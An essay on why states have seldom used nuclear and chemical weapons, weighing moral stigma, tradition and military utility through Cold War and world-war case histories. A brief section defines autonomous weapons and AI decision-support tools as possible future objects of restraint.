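# Military Usefulness or Moral Stigma: Why Some Weapons Go Unused, and What That Implies for AI

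## The puzzle of weapons that states own but do not use

Nuclear and chemical weapons belong to a small class of arms that states have built, stored and planned to use, but have rarely used. States usually use a weapon again if it proved useful in an earlier war, yet no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Few people expected this. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a "certainty" that some of the bombs would go off within ten years, and at the height of the arms race in the 1980s the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 of them, as the political scientist Nina Tannenwald recounts in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007).

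The record for chemical weapons is patchier. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), name two major breaches after the First World War: Italy's use of gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s. Lesser breaches continue. A Ukrainian investigation found that Russian troops used tear gas, which is banned in combat, against Ukrainian soldiers (Meduza, *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports*, 2026). Russia's envoy says the finding rests on a fabricated Telegram post, while 35 countries and the EU welcomed the report (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but about the most one can claim for chemical weapons is that states have rarely used them against each other since 1918.

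Non-use means not employing a weapon in war despite having it and an occasion to use it. A country without nuclear weapons shows no restraint by not using them, and neither does a nuclear power at peace. Threats do not count as use. In the article *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) counts only dropping or launching a nuclear weapon outside a test as use. Non-use is a behaviour that may or may not result from a belief that use would be wrong, so eighty years without a nuclear attack do not by themselves show that anyone thought such an attack immoral.

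### Where deterrence runs out

Most people first explain this restraint by deterrence, meaning that states fear retaliation from the state attacked or its allies. Deterrence explains the behavior of the two superpowers well from the late 1950s, when Soviet weapons began to threaten American territory and each side could expect nuclear retaliation. But even this case is not a clean test. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a conventional war in which they might have held their nuclear weapons back, so perhaps neither wanted a war of any kind.

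Deterrence is a harder explanation to apply when the opponent could not retaliate in kind. For roughly the first ten years of the nuclear era, the United States had a monopoly and then an overwhelming lead in nuclear weapons, but it did not use them in the Korean War. Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982, nor did the United States use them against Iraq in 1991.

The United States lost a long war in Vietnam to a country with no nuclear weapons. Tannenwald argues that low-yield warheads could have been decisive against ports, bridges, railways and airfields. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later thought that human losses might have been lower with nuclear weapons than in the war the United States fought. He also thought that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had counted "very little, if at all" in the decision not to use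 them.

Bundy was writing years afterwards, and deterrence did play some part. Officials worried that a nuclear strike on North Vietnam would bring China into the war. American troops were also at risk, a problem examined in 1967 by four scientists from JASON, a group of academics who advised the Defense Department. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967) noted that American forces occupied 14 highly vulnerable bases. If the Soviet Union supplied the weapons, a coordinated strike with about 100 ten-kiloton warheads, fired from the base perimeters, would have essentially annihilated the American ability to fight there. It is doubtful that the study influenced anyone, since Dyson (2003) remembered no official reaction to it. Fear of retaliation probably explains some of the restraint in Vietnam but leaves much of it unexplained.

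Deterrence explains the Soviet war in Afghanistan even less well. The war lasted nine years and killed almost 15,000 Soviet soldiers before the last troops left in February 1989, according to Gregory's *Lenin's Brain*. The Afghan resistance had no nuclear weapons, and no foreign backer was likely to start a nuclear war on its behalf. But Tannenwald's evidence comes from American archives, so Soviet leaders' thinking largely has to be inferred, and guerrillas scattered through mountains would presumably have made poor nuclear targets anyway. This section treats Afghanistan only as a nuclear case because sources disagree about chemical weapons. Price and Tannenwald list the war as a case of chemical restraint too, but Westermann (1999) writes in *The Limits of Soviet Airpower* that Soviet forces used a diverse range of their chemical weapons there.

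*Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* (The Strategist, 2015) offers another argument against deterrence as the explanation for non-use. It argues that if fear of retaliation had held leaders back, one would expect many memoirs by leaders relieved to have been deterred, but no such body of memoirs exists. This argument seems weak, because few politicians want to record that an enemy frightened them.

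### Three explanations and two ways of deciding

The remaining explanations rest on two ideas about how people decide, which *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (March and Olsen 1998) sets out for politics in general. Under a "logic of consequences", decision-makers compare options by their likely results, as when a general rejects gas because the wind may turn. Under a "logic of appropriateness", they ask what sort of situation they face, who they are, and what someone like them does in such a situation, as when a general rejects gas because civilised armies don't gas people.

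Price and Tannenwald explain non-use mainly by moral stigma, a shared judgement that a weapon is illegitimate in itself, so that using it marks the user as uncivilised. A taboo is a stigma so strong that leaders reject use without weighing the advantages and disadvantages. On this view, American officials gave nuclear weapons little serious thought in Vietnam because using them no longer counted as something their country does. Such leaders act on what they consider appropriate, but a leader who feels no scruple may still hold back because allies and voters do feel one and would punish the weapon's use. Tannenwald counts this as the taboo working "instrumentally", though it looks a lot like a calculation of consequences.

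A simpler possibility is that the weapons were seldom worth using. Military utility is the advantage a weapon gives over the available alternatives for a given task, after accounting for its drawbacks for the user. The weapons look weak mainly when compared with those alternatives. Dyson and colleagues made this comparison for tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. In bombing supply lines, one such weapon was equivalent to about 12 conventional sorties, so a fully nuclear version of the existing air campaign would have needed about 3,000 warheads a year. Nuclear blasts could block forest trails with fallen trunks, but once the enemy had cut a new path, further strikes would achieve little because the trees were already down. Against troops in the open, canisters of small conventional bombs were more cost-effective.

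The third account also concerns the consequences of using a weapon, but over a longer period. In *Taboo or tradition?*, the political scientist T. V. Paul (2010) argues that the horrendous effects of a nuclear attack would ruin the attacker's reputation, and that leaders who foresee this deter themselves. They may also fear the precedent effect, in which one state's use of a weapon makes later use by others more likely. A state may therefore leave a weapon unused even when it would be militarily useful at the time. Paul calls this restraint a tradition, which, unlike a strict taboo, can change under enough pressure.

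The three explanations therefore do not divide neatly between the two logics. Utility and tradition both rest on consequences, though utility concerns the present battle and tradition concerns the next few decades. In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review of research on nuclear non-use, Goddard and Larkin (2025) place military utility, fear of retaliation and fear of precedent on the "rationalist" side, but grant that the rationalist and normative sides are not entirely distinct. March and Olsen thought that any particular action probably contains elements of both logics. They also describe how one can turn into the other, when people adopt a practice for calculated reasons, repeat it, and end up following it as a rule. If that happened with nuclear weapons, Paul and Tannenwald could both be right, but about different decades.

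### Why the explanations are hard to tell apart

The rival accounts often predict the same behaviour, and each further year without a nuclear attack fits all of them. From the Kennedy years onward, the United States developed conventional alternatives to nuclear weapons and came to rely less on its nuclear arsenal. Tannenwald concedes that this shift fits both a growing stigma and a stalemate between two equal arsenals.

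Asking the people involved is of limited help in explaining why a weapon went unused. A government that gives up a weapon it had no use for can present the decision as a matter of conscience, and has good reason to. People with moral objections can also present them as doubts about a weapon's usefulness, and the JASON study is a rather good example. Dyson recalled that it began with a remark at a party, where a senior officer with access to President Johnson said it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to time". In *What is JASON?*, the physicist Steven Weinberg, one of Dyson's three co-authors, recalls the group's immediate thoughts that nuclear weapons would make the war more destructive, set a terrible precedent, not help much, and invite nuclear attacks on American bases. One person thus had nearly every explanation in this debate in mind before any analysis had taken place.

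The four then wrote a report that left ethics out, because moral argument would have cast doubt on their impartiality. Weinberg says they did the analysis honestly. But its conclusions were largely the expected ones, and he admits that the unstated ethical reasons would have ruled out taking part if the opposite conclusions had seemed likely. A historian who had only the report would count it as evidence for the military usefulness explanation.

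To get around the problem, Tannenwald searches the records of private meetings for remarks that something is simply wrong, and for remarks that other people's belief in its wrongness is getting in the way. The second kind is more persuasive, since an official who wants to use nuclear weapons has no motive to invent a taboo against them. An absence of moral talk proves little, because people with moral objections will make practical arguments if those are the ones officials take seriously in such meetings.

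The causes also influence one another. Historians of the Second World War usually give three reasons why the armies did not use gas in battle: threats of retaliation, a general abhorrence backed by public opinion and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 (the treaty against chemical warfare), and a lack of preparation. Price and Tannenwald reply that the armies were unprepared partly because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. In Korea, American officers disagreed about whether the battlefield offered suitable nuclear targets. They tended to find targets if they wanted to use the bomb and none if they opposed it, so even estimates of its military utility may have depended on how people already felt about the weapon.

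When a weapon is useful but stigmatised, the utility account predicts that states will use it and the stigma account predicts that they will refrain, so such cases can help decide between the two. In Price and Tannenwald's example from the Pacific war, gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels, and Japan posed no threat of retaliation in kind, but the United States still did not use it. This is evidence against utility as a complete explanation if one accepts their estimate of how well gas would have worked, though they are arguing for the importance of stigma. The example does not separate stigma from tradition, because a prudent state worried about its reputation would also have refrained. Telling those two apart requires seeing what happens as the stakes rise, because calculated restraint, unlike a real taboo, should give way at some point.

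If states don't use a weapon that is useless but carries no stigma, then stigma isn't necessary for non-use. Failed and obsolete designs of this kind must be common, but hardly anyone studies them because nobody finds their non-use puzzling. Scholars study notorious weapons instead, so the literature probably makes stigma seem to accompany non-use more often than it does.

### Which AI is in question

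With AI, it is less obvious what a state would be refraining from. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An example is a drone that searches an area, picks out a vehicle and dives on it unaided. A drone that a pilot steers into the vehicle by video link does not qualify, even if it relies heavily on software to fly, and neither does a missile that flies itself to a point an officer has chosen, because in both cases a person selects the target.

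AI decision-support software sifts images or intercepted signals and recommends targets, but a person decides whether to attack. This division is clear in principle but can blur in practice. An officer who approves a long list of targets at a few seconds per name has formally made every decision, but may have exercised little judgment. AI in the wider economy is further removed from weapons. It is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with many civilian and military uses. The same image-recognition methods, for example, can sort parcels or find tanks.

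A state could renounce the first of these and keep the other two. That would be hard to verify, because a vehicle destroyed by an autonomous drone looks much like one destroyed by a piloted drone, and a software setting may determine which way a single aircraft operates. Nuclear non-use never had this problem because a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. States have also had eighty years to form habits about nuclear weapons, and less time to do so with autonomous weapons. Larkin, interviewed for IGCC's *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, observes that disputes over which norms should apply are often most extreme when uncertainty is high, including when a technology is new.

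## The case that moral stigma restrains states

In August 1945 hardly anyone in the American government thought of the atomic bomb as a forbidden weapon. Firebombing had already destroyed much of urban Japan, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other modern explosive. In a poll shortly after the war, about 86 percent of Americans approved of its use. Anyone who credits stigma with the long restraint since then has to explain where the stigma came from, as Tannenwald tries to do in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005). Critics sometimes overstate her claim, which is that deterrence and luck played a part but no explanation works without the taboo.

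### How the bomb became a separate kind of weapon

The Second World War offered two models for the atomic bomb's future. One was strategic bombing, and the US Air Force planned to drop atomic bombs on enemy cities in the next war. The other was poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War but left in storage during the Second. The Franck report, written by atomic scientists in June 1945 to argue for alternatives to dropping the bomb on Japan, suggested that the public might come to reject the bomb as it had rejected gas. Some American officials feared this too once news of radiation deaths arrived from Japan. General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project, joined a War Department effort to downplay the radiation.

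President Truman, who had ordered the bombings, did little to make the atomic bomb seem normal afterwards. In 1946 he gave custody of it to a civilian commission rather than the armed forces, and he later said "this isn't a military weapon", because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. The United Nations also distinguished atomic weapons from conventional ones. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, dealt partly with eliminating atomic weapons and others "adaptable to mass destruction". In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon of comparable effect. Vannevar Bush, the American science administrator who drafted the original phrase, had mainly biological weapons in mind, but the category grouped the bomb with gas, which was already banned.

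Mass opposition to the bomb came later. In 1950 about 500 million people signed a communist-led petition to ban it, and after the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954 a broader movement grew in North America, Western Europe and Japan. It focused mainly on fallout. Scientists had found radioactive strontium in milk products and animal bones, and campaigners used such findings to get people to see the bomb less as a very large explosive and more as a poison. By the mid-1950s most Americans opposed using nuclear weapons first, well before most of their leaders did.

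President Eisenhower's administration tried to undo the stigma against nuclear weapons. In October 1953 it adopted a policy of treating them as available like other munitions. Eisenhower told a press conference in 1955 that one should use them "just exactly as you would use a bullet", a remark Tannenwald quotes to show how far attitudes have since moved. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued for years that small warheads need not cause vast destruction and that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was false. By 1957 Dulles conceded that world opinion would not accept their use in local wars. The most powerful government in the world had tried for about five years to make these weapons ordinary and failed, which is good evidence against the view that great powers simply invent whatever norms suit them.

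This doesn't rule out power politics as an explanation, though. The Soviet Union had the larger conventional army and relied less on nuclear weapons, so a norm against using them constrained it less, and it promoted one energetically. Tannenwald grants this, but replies that Soviet propaganda worked because it agreed with what Western campaigners and many poorer countries already wanted. From 1961 the poorer countries had enough votes in the General Assembly to pass resolutions equating nuclear use with crimes against humanity, and American officials felt obliged to show some progress on arms control in response. She also allows for chance, and thinks the taboo might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

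### Three effects of a taboo

In Tannenwald's theory, the most obvious effect of a taboo is to constrain leaders by making use of the weapon politically damaging, even for those who have no moral objection to it. She also thinks the taboo helps define what a civilised state is. Once it does, leaders no longer feel it as outside pressure, because using the weapon would contradict their idea of their own country.

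By marking some weapons as unacceptable, a taboo can also make others look acceptable by contrast. Tannenwald finds this in the 1991 Gulf War, when American officials ruled out nuclear weapons but the coalition used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon. Coalition bombing also wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and a great many civilians later died of disease and shortages. Officials generally argued that they could now do equivalent damage without the moral drawback of nuclear weapons, not that nuclear weapons were too destructive. A stigma may therefore keep a weapon out of a war entirely while doing little to reduce the harm to the people living through it.

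### What officials said in private

The Korean War was the first test of whether stigma would restrain states. In November 1950 a State Department officer warned that atomic bombing might achieve the same military results as conventional bombing but have a vastly different effect on world opinion, because the bomb had become "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". The warning is useful evidence because it compares the two kinds of bombing on the assumption that their military results are equal. If people condemn one weapon more than another that achieves the same thing, the extra condemnation is stigma, whatever its origin.

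Truman seems to have felt this stigma himself. His air force chief, Hoyt Vandenberg, tried the largest conventional bomb in the arsenal on a dam on the Yalu River. It did little damage, and he reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy the dam. Dean Rusk, then a State Department official, recalled that Truman refused to use one. Truman later wrote that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. But he added that he could not order a third world war, so it is hard to separate his moral objection from his fear of escalation.

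Eisenhower and Dulles had no moral objection to using nuclear weapons, which makes them better witnesses to the stigma's effect. Their National Security Council discussed using the weapons in Korea seven times in the spring of 1953. On 31 March Dulles told the president that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb", and urged an effort to dispel that feeling. Eisenhower agreed that the "tabu" would have to be destroyed. Part of Dulles's remark stayed classified until December 1996, so neither man was speaking to influence the public or Moscow. Eisenhower kept telling sceptical generals that the weapons were cost-effective, so a belief that they were useless cannot explain his frustration. The exchange shows that other people held the taboo and that two leaders who didn't hold it still treated it as a reason against using the weapons, though a prudent leader protecting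 his country's reputation would have done the same.

In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a contingency plan to attack China if the truce talks collapsed. As one general outlined it, American forces would drive Chinese troops out of their dug-in positions with mustard gas, then hit them in the open with tactical atomic weapons. The operation would have broken both the chemical and nuclear taboos. China agreed to acceptable truce terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald plausibly argues that the nuclear taboo had bought time by preventing a casual resort to the bomb, but the plan suggests that in 1953 the stigma discouraged nuclear use without ruling it out.

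By the time of the Vietnam War, some officials would hardly discuss using nuclear weapons. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the military, presented several hypothetical weapons to planners at the State Department. In each design, a nuclear explosion would only propel metal projectiles or loads of conventional weapons, so the effects on the target would be purely conventional. In one version the nuclear explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners opposed every version. Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off any nuclear explosive in war, whatever its type and wherever it exploded.

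Cohen had designed his examples to avoid problems such as fallout on Vietnamese civilians or a lack of suitable targets, so those objections do not explain that reaction. The reaction fits a taboo, but it might also fit a fear of precedent, since an official who wanted to keep a clear line between nuclear and conventional war would have had reason to reject even a harmless-looking exception. The story also rests on Cohen's own account, which he published in 1983 as a frustrated enthusiast for these weapons.

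Other records from the period show people refusing even to consider using nuclear weapons, which is closer to a taboo in the strict sense. A White House memo of September 1967 listed seven ways to speed up the war. The last, which the memo described as "virtually unthinkable", was to create a wasteland in the southern part of North Vietnam with low-yield nuclear weapons. Early in 1968 General William Westmoreland, the American commander, set up a secret group to study nuclear options for defending Khe Sanh, a besieged marine base. Washington quickly closed it down for fear of a leak. These cases suggest motives of conviction and embarrassment respectively, and the two must often have worked together.

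Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, and Rusk, by then secretary of state, both said that they had privately opposed ever using nuclear weapons first, though Rusk allowed a possible exception for a massive Soviet attack on Western Europe. Their statements are stronger evidence than they may look, because NATO's defence depended on threatening first use, which gave both men every reason to sound more willing than they were. But most of the testimony dates from decades later. In 1997 McNamara insisted that world opinion had played no part and that nuclear use was neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. Tannenwald doubts his claim about world opinion. McNamara also gave both a moral and a practical reason, so his answer doesn't establish that the moral reason alone would have been enough.

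President Nixon is a simpler case, because he probably saw nothing wrong with using the bomb. In 1969 his staff planned a massive attack on North Vietnam and, in a separate and even more secret study, examined tactical nuclear strikes on the railways from China. Nixon cancelled the attack after huge protests that October. Tannenwald sees little reason to think he would have held back if he could have used nuclear weapons in secret. Alexander Haig, who helped plan the operation and rejected the moral argument against nuclear weapons, later complained that this argument had taken on "the force of religious belief" among Americans. But the protesters were marching against the war as a whole and knew nothing of the nuclear study, so their effect on Nixon is stronger evidence for the power of public opinion in general than for a specifically nuclear taboo.

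American leaders rejected nuclear use faster in the Gulf War. In October 1990 Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, asked about nuclear options. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered that they should not even think about them, though he had the options studied anyway. "You know we're not going to let that genie loose," Powell added, which sounds at least as much like worry about precedent as like moral horror. In December President Bush privately decided not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used gas, but in public his officials left Iraq uncertain about how the United States would respond.

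The remark that is hardest to explain without a taboo came from John Sununu, the White House chief of staff. Asked about tactical nuclear weapons, he reportedly said that "we just don't do things like that". He was appealing to what sort of people "we" are, and he mentioned no consequences. But Tannenwald heard the remark second-hand in an interview, and it was easy to say in a war that the coalition could win without nuclear weapons.

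### Why gas and not shrapnel

Bullets, shrapnel and flamethrowers also kill people horribly, so cruelty alone can't explain why gas became taboo. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, the political scientist Richard Price looks for the explanation in a chain of historical accidents. In 1899 the Hague Peace Conference banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, although nobody had yet developed any, and the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. The United States refused to join, and one of its delegates noticed that others were already inclined to attach "odium" to the refusal (Price 1995).

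Gas also resembled poison, which people already despised. The rule against poison passed at the Hague with no controversy and little discussion, because nobody thought it needed a justification. Nearly half a century earlier, during the Crimean War, the British had rejected a proposal to release choking smoke from ships, arguing that no honourable combatant could use it. Unlike a better artillery shell, a new weapon that killed through the air people breathed could provoke this older aversion.

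The First World War could have ended the ban on gas weapons. Germany released chlorine from cylinders in the trenches and argued that this was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces. According to Price and Tannenwald, the ban recovered partly because the chemical industry and the gas-warfare lobby in Britain and the United States wildly exaggerated the danger of gas after the war. They hoped to secure tariffs and save their departments, but they frightened the public and strengthened the case for prohibition.

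At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts recommended treating gas like any other weapon, but Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, pushed through a complete ban on first use. The delegates again accepted the ban as nothing new because earlier treaties had condemned gas. The Washington treaty never came into force, but its clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Each ban thus drew its authority from the one before, starting with a declaration made before the weapon existed.

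Gas poorly fits the main alternative to Price's explanation, which is that states only give up weapons that don't work. One writer on air warfare proposed in 1928 that law restricts a weapon roughly in inverse proportion to its effectiveness. Yet military establishments often judged gas useful, though they argued about wind and logistics and never settled the question. Gas was also easier to defend against than other recent offensive weapons, which makes the special dread of it even stranger.

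From the start, the stigma protected some peoples more than others. The 1899 declaration bound its signatories only in wars among themselves, and Price connects this to a wider division of the world into civilised nations, which regulated their wars, and everyone else. Italy used the division to excuse its gas attacks of 1935–36, saying that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, invoked it from the other side in 1988, when he defended his country's use of gas by telling his critics that they lived on a "civilized continent". The belief that discouraged Europeans from gassing each other also seems to have made it easier to gas people who were not considered civilised.

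Germany had claimed that gas was a humane weapon, but Italy and Iraq did not. Price takes this as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger, since violators no longer challenged its central idea. That seems right, although Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and a government that denies using a weapon can hardly call it humane. Non-use also became a reason for further non-use. At a US Senate hearing in 1990, someone remarked that gas must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used it (meaning in battle), though no one present knew why he hadn't.

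### When two moral commitments collide

American restraint in the Pacific was less secure than the absence of gas attacks suggests. In late May 1945, during the costly battle for Okinawa, General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, proposed using gas against the last pockets of Japanese resistance. He argued that it was no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers and that troops need not use it near civilians. Some of the earlier barriers to using gas had weakened by then. President Roosevelt, who firmly opposed it, had died in April, and wartime propaganda had made the Japanese seem less than human to much of the American public. The proposal had gone no further when Japan surrendered in August.

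In *Unthinkable and Tragic* (International Organization, 2013), Thomas Dolan discusses the episode as a conflict between two moral commitments. A commander who would be ashamed to use gas merely to save money or time also has an obligation to his soldiers. When keeping the taboo means letting them die, he may break it reluctantly and still regard it as binding.

The conflict Marshall faced seriously complicates the stigma account because it is normal in war. Nearly every proposal to use a terrible weapon comes with the argument that it will save lives. This also makes a taboo harder to distinguish from prudent restraint, since leaders may abandon either as casualties mount. The difference would lie in how they reach the decision. A leader who holds a taboo should be reluctant and look for limits on use, as Marshall did when he confined gas to isolated troops. His comparison of gas with flamethrowers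 fits a taboo less well, because saying that gas is no worse than weapons already in use denies that it is special, much as Dulles would deny that nuclear weapons were special a few years later.

### Moral words and practical motives

Sceptics can object that people often profess principles they don't act on, and that the United States gave up very little by acting on principle in 1991. Tannenwald's best answer is what people like Eisenhower, who wanted the taboo gone, said in private. She also looks at who had to justify themselves. In 1945 it was the few officials with doubts about the bomb, and by the 1960s it was anyone who wanted to study its use in Vietnam. In 1991, commentators dismissed the few public advocates of nuclear strikes as cranks.

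Her answer on the Gulf War is less convincing. She agrees that the coalition had good conventional alternatives and did not need nuclear weapons, but says those alternatives existed partly because decades of stigma had encouraged the United States to develop them. This may well be true, but she makes a similar argument about public opinion and about the army's lack of readiness for nuclear war in Korea. If practical obstacles to using a weapon can count as indirect effects of the taboo, it is hard to say what evidence would count against her explanation.

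Scott Sagan, another political scientist, agrees that restraint is real but attributes it to prudence and concern about precedents. Tannenwald replies that leaders themselves spoke of a taboo and felt an obligation. Their use of the word is weak evidence, since Eisenhower used it while considering atomic strikes. A better test is what happens after a violation. A convention that depends on reciprocity should collapse once someone breaks it, but a taboo can survive because people can go on condemning the act. After Italy's gas attacks in Ethiopia, some observers expected gas to be used routinely in the next European war, but it was not. This somewhat favours Tannenwald's view, although Europeans may simply have thought that a colonial war set no precedent for their own. Tannenwald doubts that the nuclear taboo would survive a breach so easily, because a nuclear attack is public and the society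 of states is small.

### What a new stigma would need

Both authors' histories imply some conditions for moral stigma, though neither gives a method for creating it. One condition is that people need a recognisable category to condemn. Supporters of the nuclear taboo defended the nuclear category even against exceptions that looked harmless. The United States gave up "peaceful" nuclear explosions for industry in 1974, partly because they interfered with arms control. The strategist Thomas Schelling thought the decisive argument against them was that they would get the world used to nuclear blasts. Tannenwald worries about very small warheads for the same reason.

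Visible victims help people take a rule seriously, as radiation sickness in Japan and fallout in milk did for nuclear weapons. The 1899 ban on gas was not a response to victims, however, so a rule can form without them. Committed campaigners also have to keep raising the subject with governments that would rather drop it, as the anti-nuclear movement did in the 1950s and landmine campaigners did later. They need a place to make their case, which for nuclear weapons was the UN. They also need enough time, and Tannenwald thinks the slow spread of nuclear weapons to other countries allowed the taboo to form before many governments had an interest in using them.

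The link to identity probably matters most for whether a stigma lasts, since a leader who thinks "we don't do that" needs less pressure from protesters to hold back. That link is also the hardest condition to create on purpose. For gas, it grew out of an existing idea of civilised warfare, with all its exclusions.

These conditions come from two successful cases, so it's unclear which are necessary. Incendiary bombs never acquired a comparable taboo, even though the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately at Hiroshima. States eventually singled out incendiary weapons in a 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. The protocol restricts their use near civilians, especially from the air, but doesn't ban them outright. Many victims and a separate legal category may therefore not be enough to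 make a weapon taboo.

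## The case that unused weapons were not worth using

In 1928 M. W. Royse, a writer on air warfare, proposed that law restricts a weapon roughly in inverse proportion to its effectiveness. He was talking about treaties, in which, on this view, governments give up the weapons they can spare. The wider utility thesis extends this reasoning to conduct in war. It holds that an army that leaves a weapon in storage has probably found something that does the job better, and that the moral objections come afterwards. Price's history shows that gas fits this thesis badly in some respects, but the thesis has the advantage of assuming little beyond the uncontroversial point that generals want to win.

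Susan Martin of King's College London uses structural realism to develop a more careful version of this argument. Structural realists reason that because no authority stands above states to protect them, states must put security first, above all in wartime. In *Norms, Military Utility, and the Use/Non-use of Weapons* (2016), Martin concedes that realists had mostly assumed, without demonstrating it, that utility decides which weapons states use. She distinguishes three senses in which a weapon can be useful. A herbicide is technically effective if it kills the leaves, has tactical utility if fewer leaves mean fewer ambushes, and is strategically effective if fewer ambushes are worth the reaction in Moscow, Beijing and allied capitals.

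Martin includes political damage abroad in the strategic part, so foreign disgust at a weapon can become a reason the weapon isn't useful. If stigma can count as a lack of usefulness, no case could ever count against the utility thesis. The thesis differs from the stigma explanation only if usefulness means what the weapon does to the enemy, compared with the alternatives, and disgust is a separate reason not to use it. In practice, Martin mostly keeps usefulness and disgust separate.

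### Weed killer and tear gas in Vietnam

American forces in Vietnam used herbicides such as Agent Orange to strip forests and kill crops, and irritants, chiefly the tear gas CS, to drive people out of tunnels and bunkers. Both were close to the kinds of chemical weapons that the United States condemned, so they show how officials treat a weapon of doubtful legitimacy that might be useful.

In November 1961, President Kennedy's advisers told him that deciding whether to use herbicides meant weighing military gain against disapproval. The deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, thought disapproval might be reason enough to refuse, but he leaned towards a controlled programme. Rusk expected an intense communist propaganda campaign about "germ warfare" but recommended going ahead anyway. Kennedy approved a limited trial of defoliation, but waited until October 1962 to approve a trial of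 crop destruction, which looked worse. Over the next decade, aircraft sprayed almost 77 million litres of herbicide on about 2.6 million hectares.

Edward Murrow, the head of the US Information Agency, came closest to a moral objection. He wrote that Americans had a tradition of not using food as a weapon of war. But he opened the memo by granting that if herbicides would decide the war, the United States must use them, and he closed it by asking for time to prepare the publicity. Martin suspects that the opening was an obligatory show of loyalty. If so, it is better evidence of what an official had to say to get a hearing than of what Murrow believed.

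Officials also thought they could reduce the political damage from the stigma. One advised colleagues to avoid the term "chemical warfare" and talk about weed killers. The American command in the Pacific suggested that South Vietnam use CS on rioters first, so that its government could say it was treating its enemies no worse than its own people. Martin's officials treated the stigma more like a public relations problem they could manage, whereas Tannenwald describes the taboo as a constraint that leaders find already in place.

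The history of tear gas in Vietnam supports this. American forces paused its use after the Associated Press revealed it in March 1965, prompting protests at home and abroad. In September an American lieutenant colonel used it without authorization where civilians were mixed in with fighters. Newspapers praised this as humane, and by December commanders could use tear gas as they saw fit. Officials in Washington made little effort to limit them to humane uses, and commanders soon combined CS, a type of tear gas, with conventional weapons to make attacks deadlier. Ellison's *Chemical Warfare during the Vietnam War* (2011) also traces this change. By mid-1969 American forces had used 13.7 million pounds of CS.

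This is good evidence that a useful weapon can be used despite a norm against it, at least when someone can describe it as an exception, but weaker evidence that norms don't matter. As Martin pointed out in a correction to the article, the United States had signed but not ratified the Geneva Protocol, yet officials never claimed to be free of it. They claimed instead that it didn't cover weed killer and tear gas, a position that 80 members of the UN General Assembly voted to reject in 1969.

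The larger gap in Martin's argument concerns the weapons the United States did not use. By 1968 it had stockpiled close to 40,000 tons of chemical warfare agents. Martin states that lethal gas had no military utility in Vietnam but leaves the demonstration to later work. Someone who thinks stigma kept the gas from being used would want to see that demonstration, because American soldiers wanted something that would empty a tunnel, and mustard gas would presumably have done that too.

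Agent Orange is also a problem for her argument. In 1969 researchers published evidence that it caused stillbirths and malformations in mice. The Pentagon restricted it to areas away from people, then suspended its use in April 1970 over the military's protests. It still worked as well on trees, but officials could no longer say it was harmless to humans, which had been their whole argument for why it wasn't chemical warfare. The war was winding down by then, so the military lost less by giving it up than it would have in 1965, but this still looks like a norm overriding a military request.

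### How many gas attacks there were

Each side can choose its own case studies, so statistics would help. In 2019 three researchers published a statistical test in the *Nonproliferation Review* and concluded that norms explain the non-use of chemical weapons better than deterrence does. They counted 222 cases of chemical weapons use in twentieth-century wars between states, and found that use fell sharply over time.

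Two critics replied in the same journal in 2020 after checking the underlying dataset. They found that the 222 entries were pairs of countries at war with each other, which the compilers had checked for the use of chemical or biological weapons. The compilers had recorded no violations for 173 of these pairs, and only 29 met the original study's threshold. Five of the 29 concerned other things, such as expanding bullets and biological weapons. A sixth was a supposed German gas attack on the Soviet Union, but according to the source cited for it, Germany did not use gas.

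That left 23 pairs, from four wars: the First World War, Italy's invasion of Ethiopia, Japan's war in China and the Iran-Iraq war. Eighteen of the 23 came from the First World War and only two from after 1945. There were fewer than 23 independent decisions, because a government that has decided to gas one member of an alliance has more or less decided to gas the others.

The correction matters because a fall from hundreds of cases to almost none would need a powerful explanation, and a growing norm might be one. One enormous outbreak followed by three others may not need such an explanation. The critics think gas was essentially obsolete in wars between states decades before the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons outright, came into force in 1997. They also complain that the study did not examine whether states had any military reason to use gas. It compared norms with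 deterrence, as though every state that could use gas would do so unless something stopped it.

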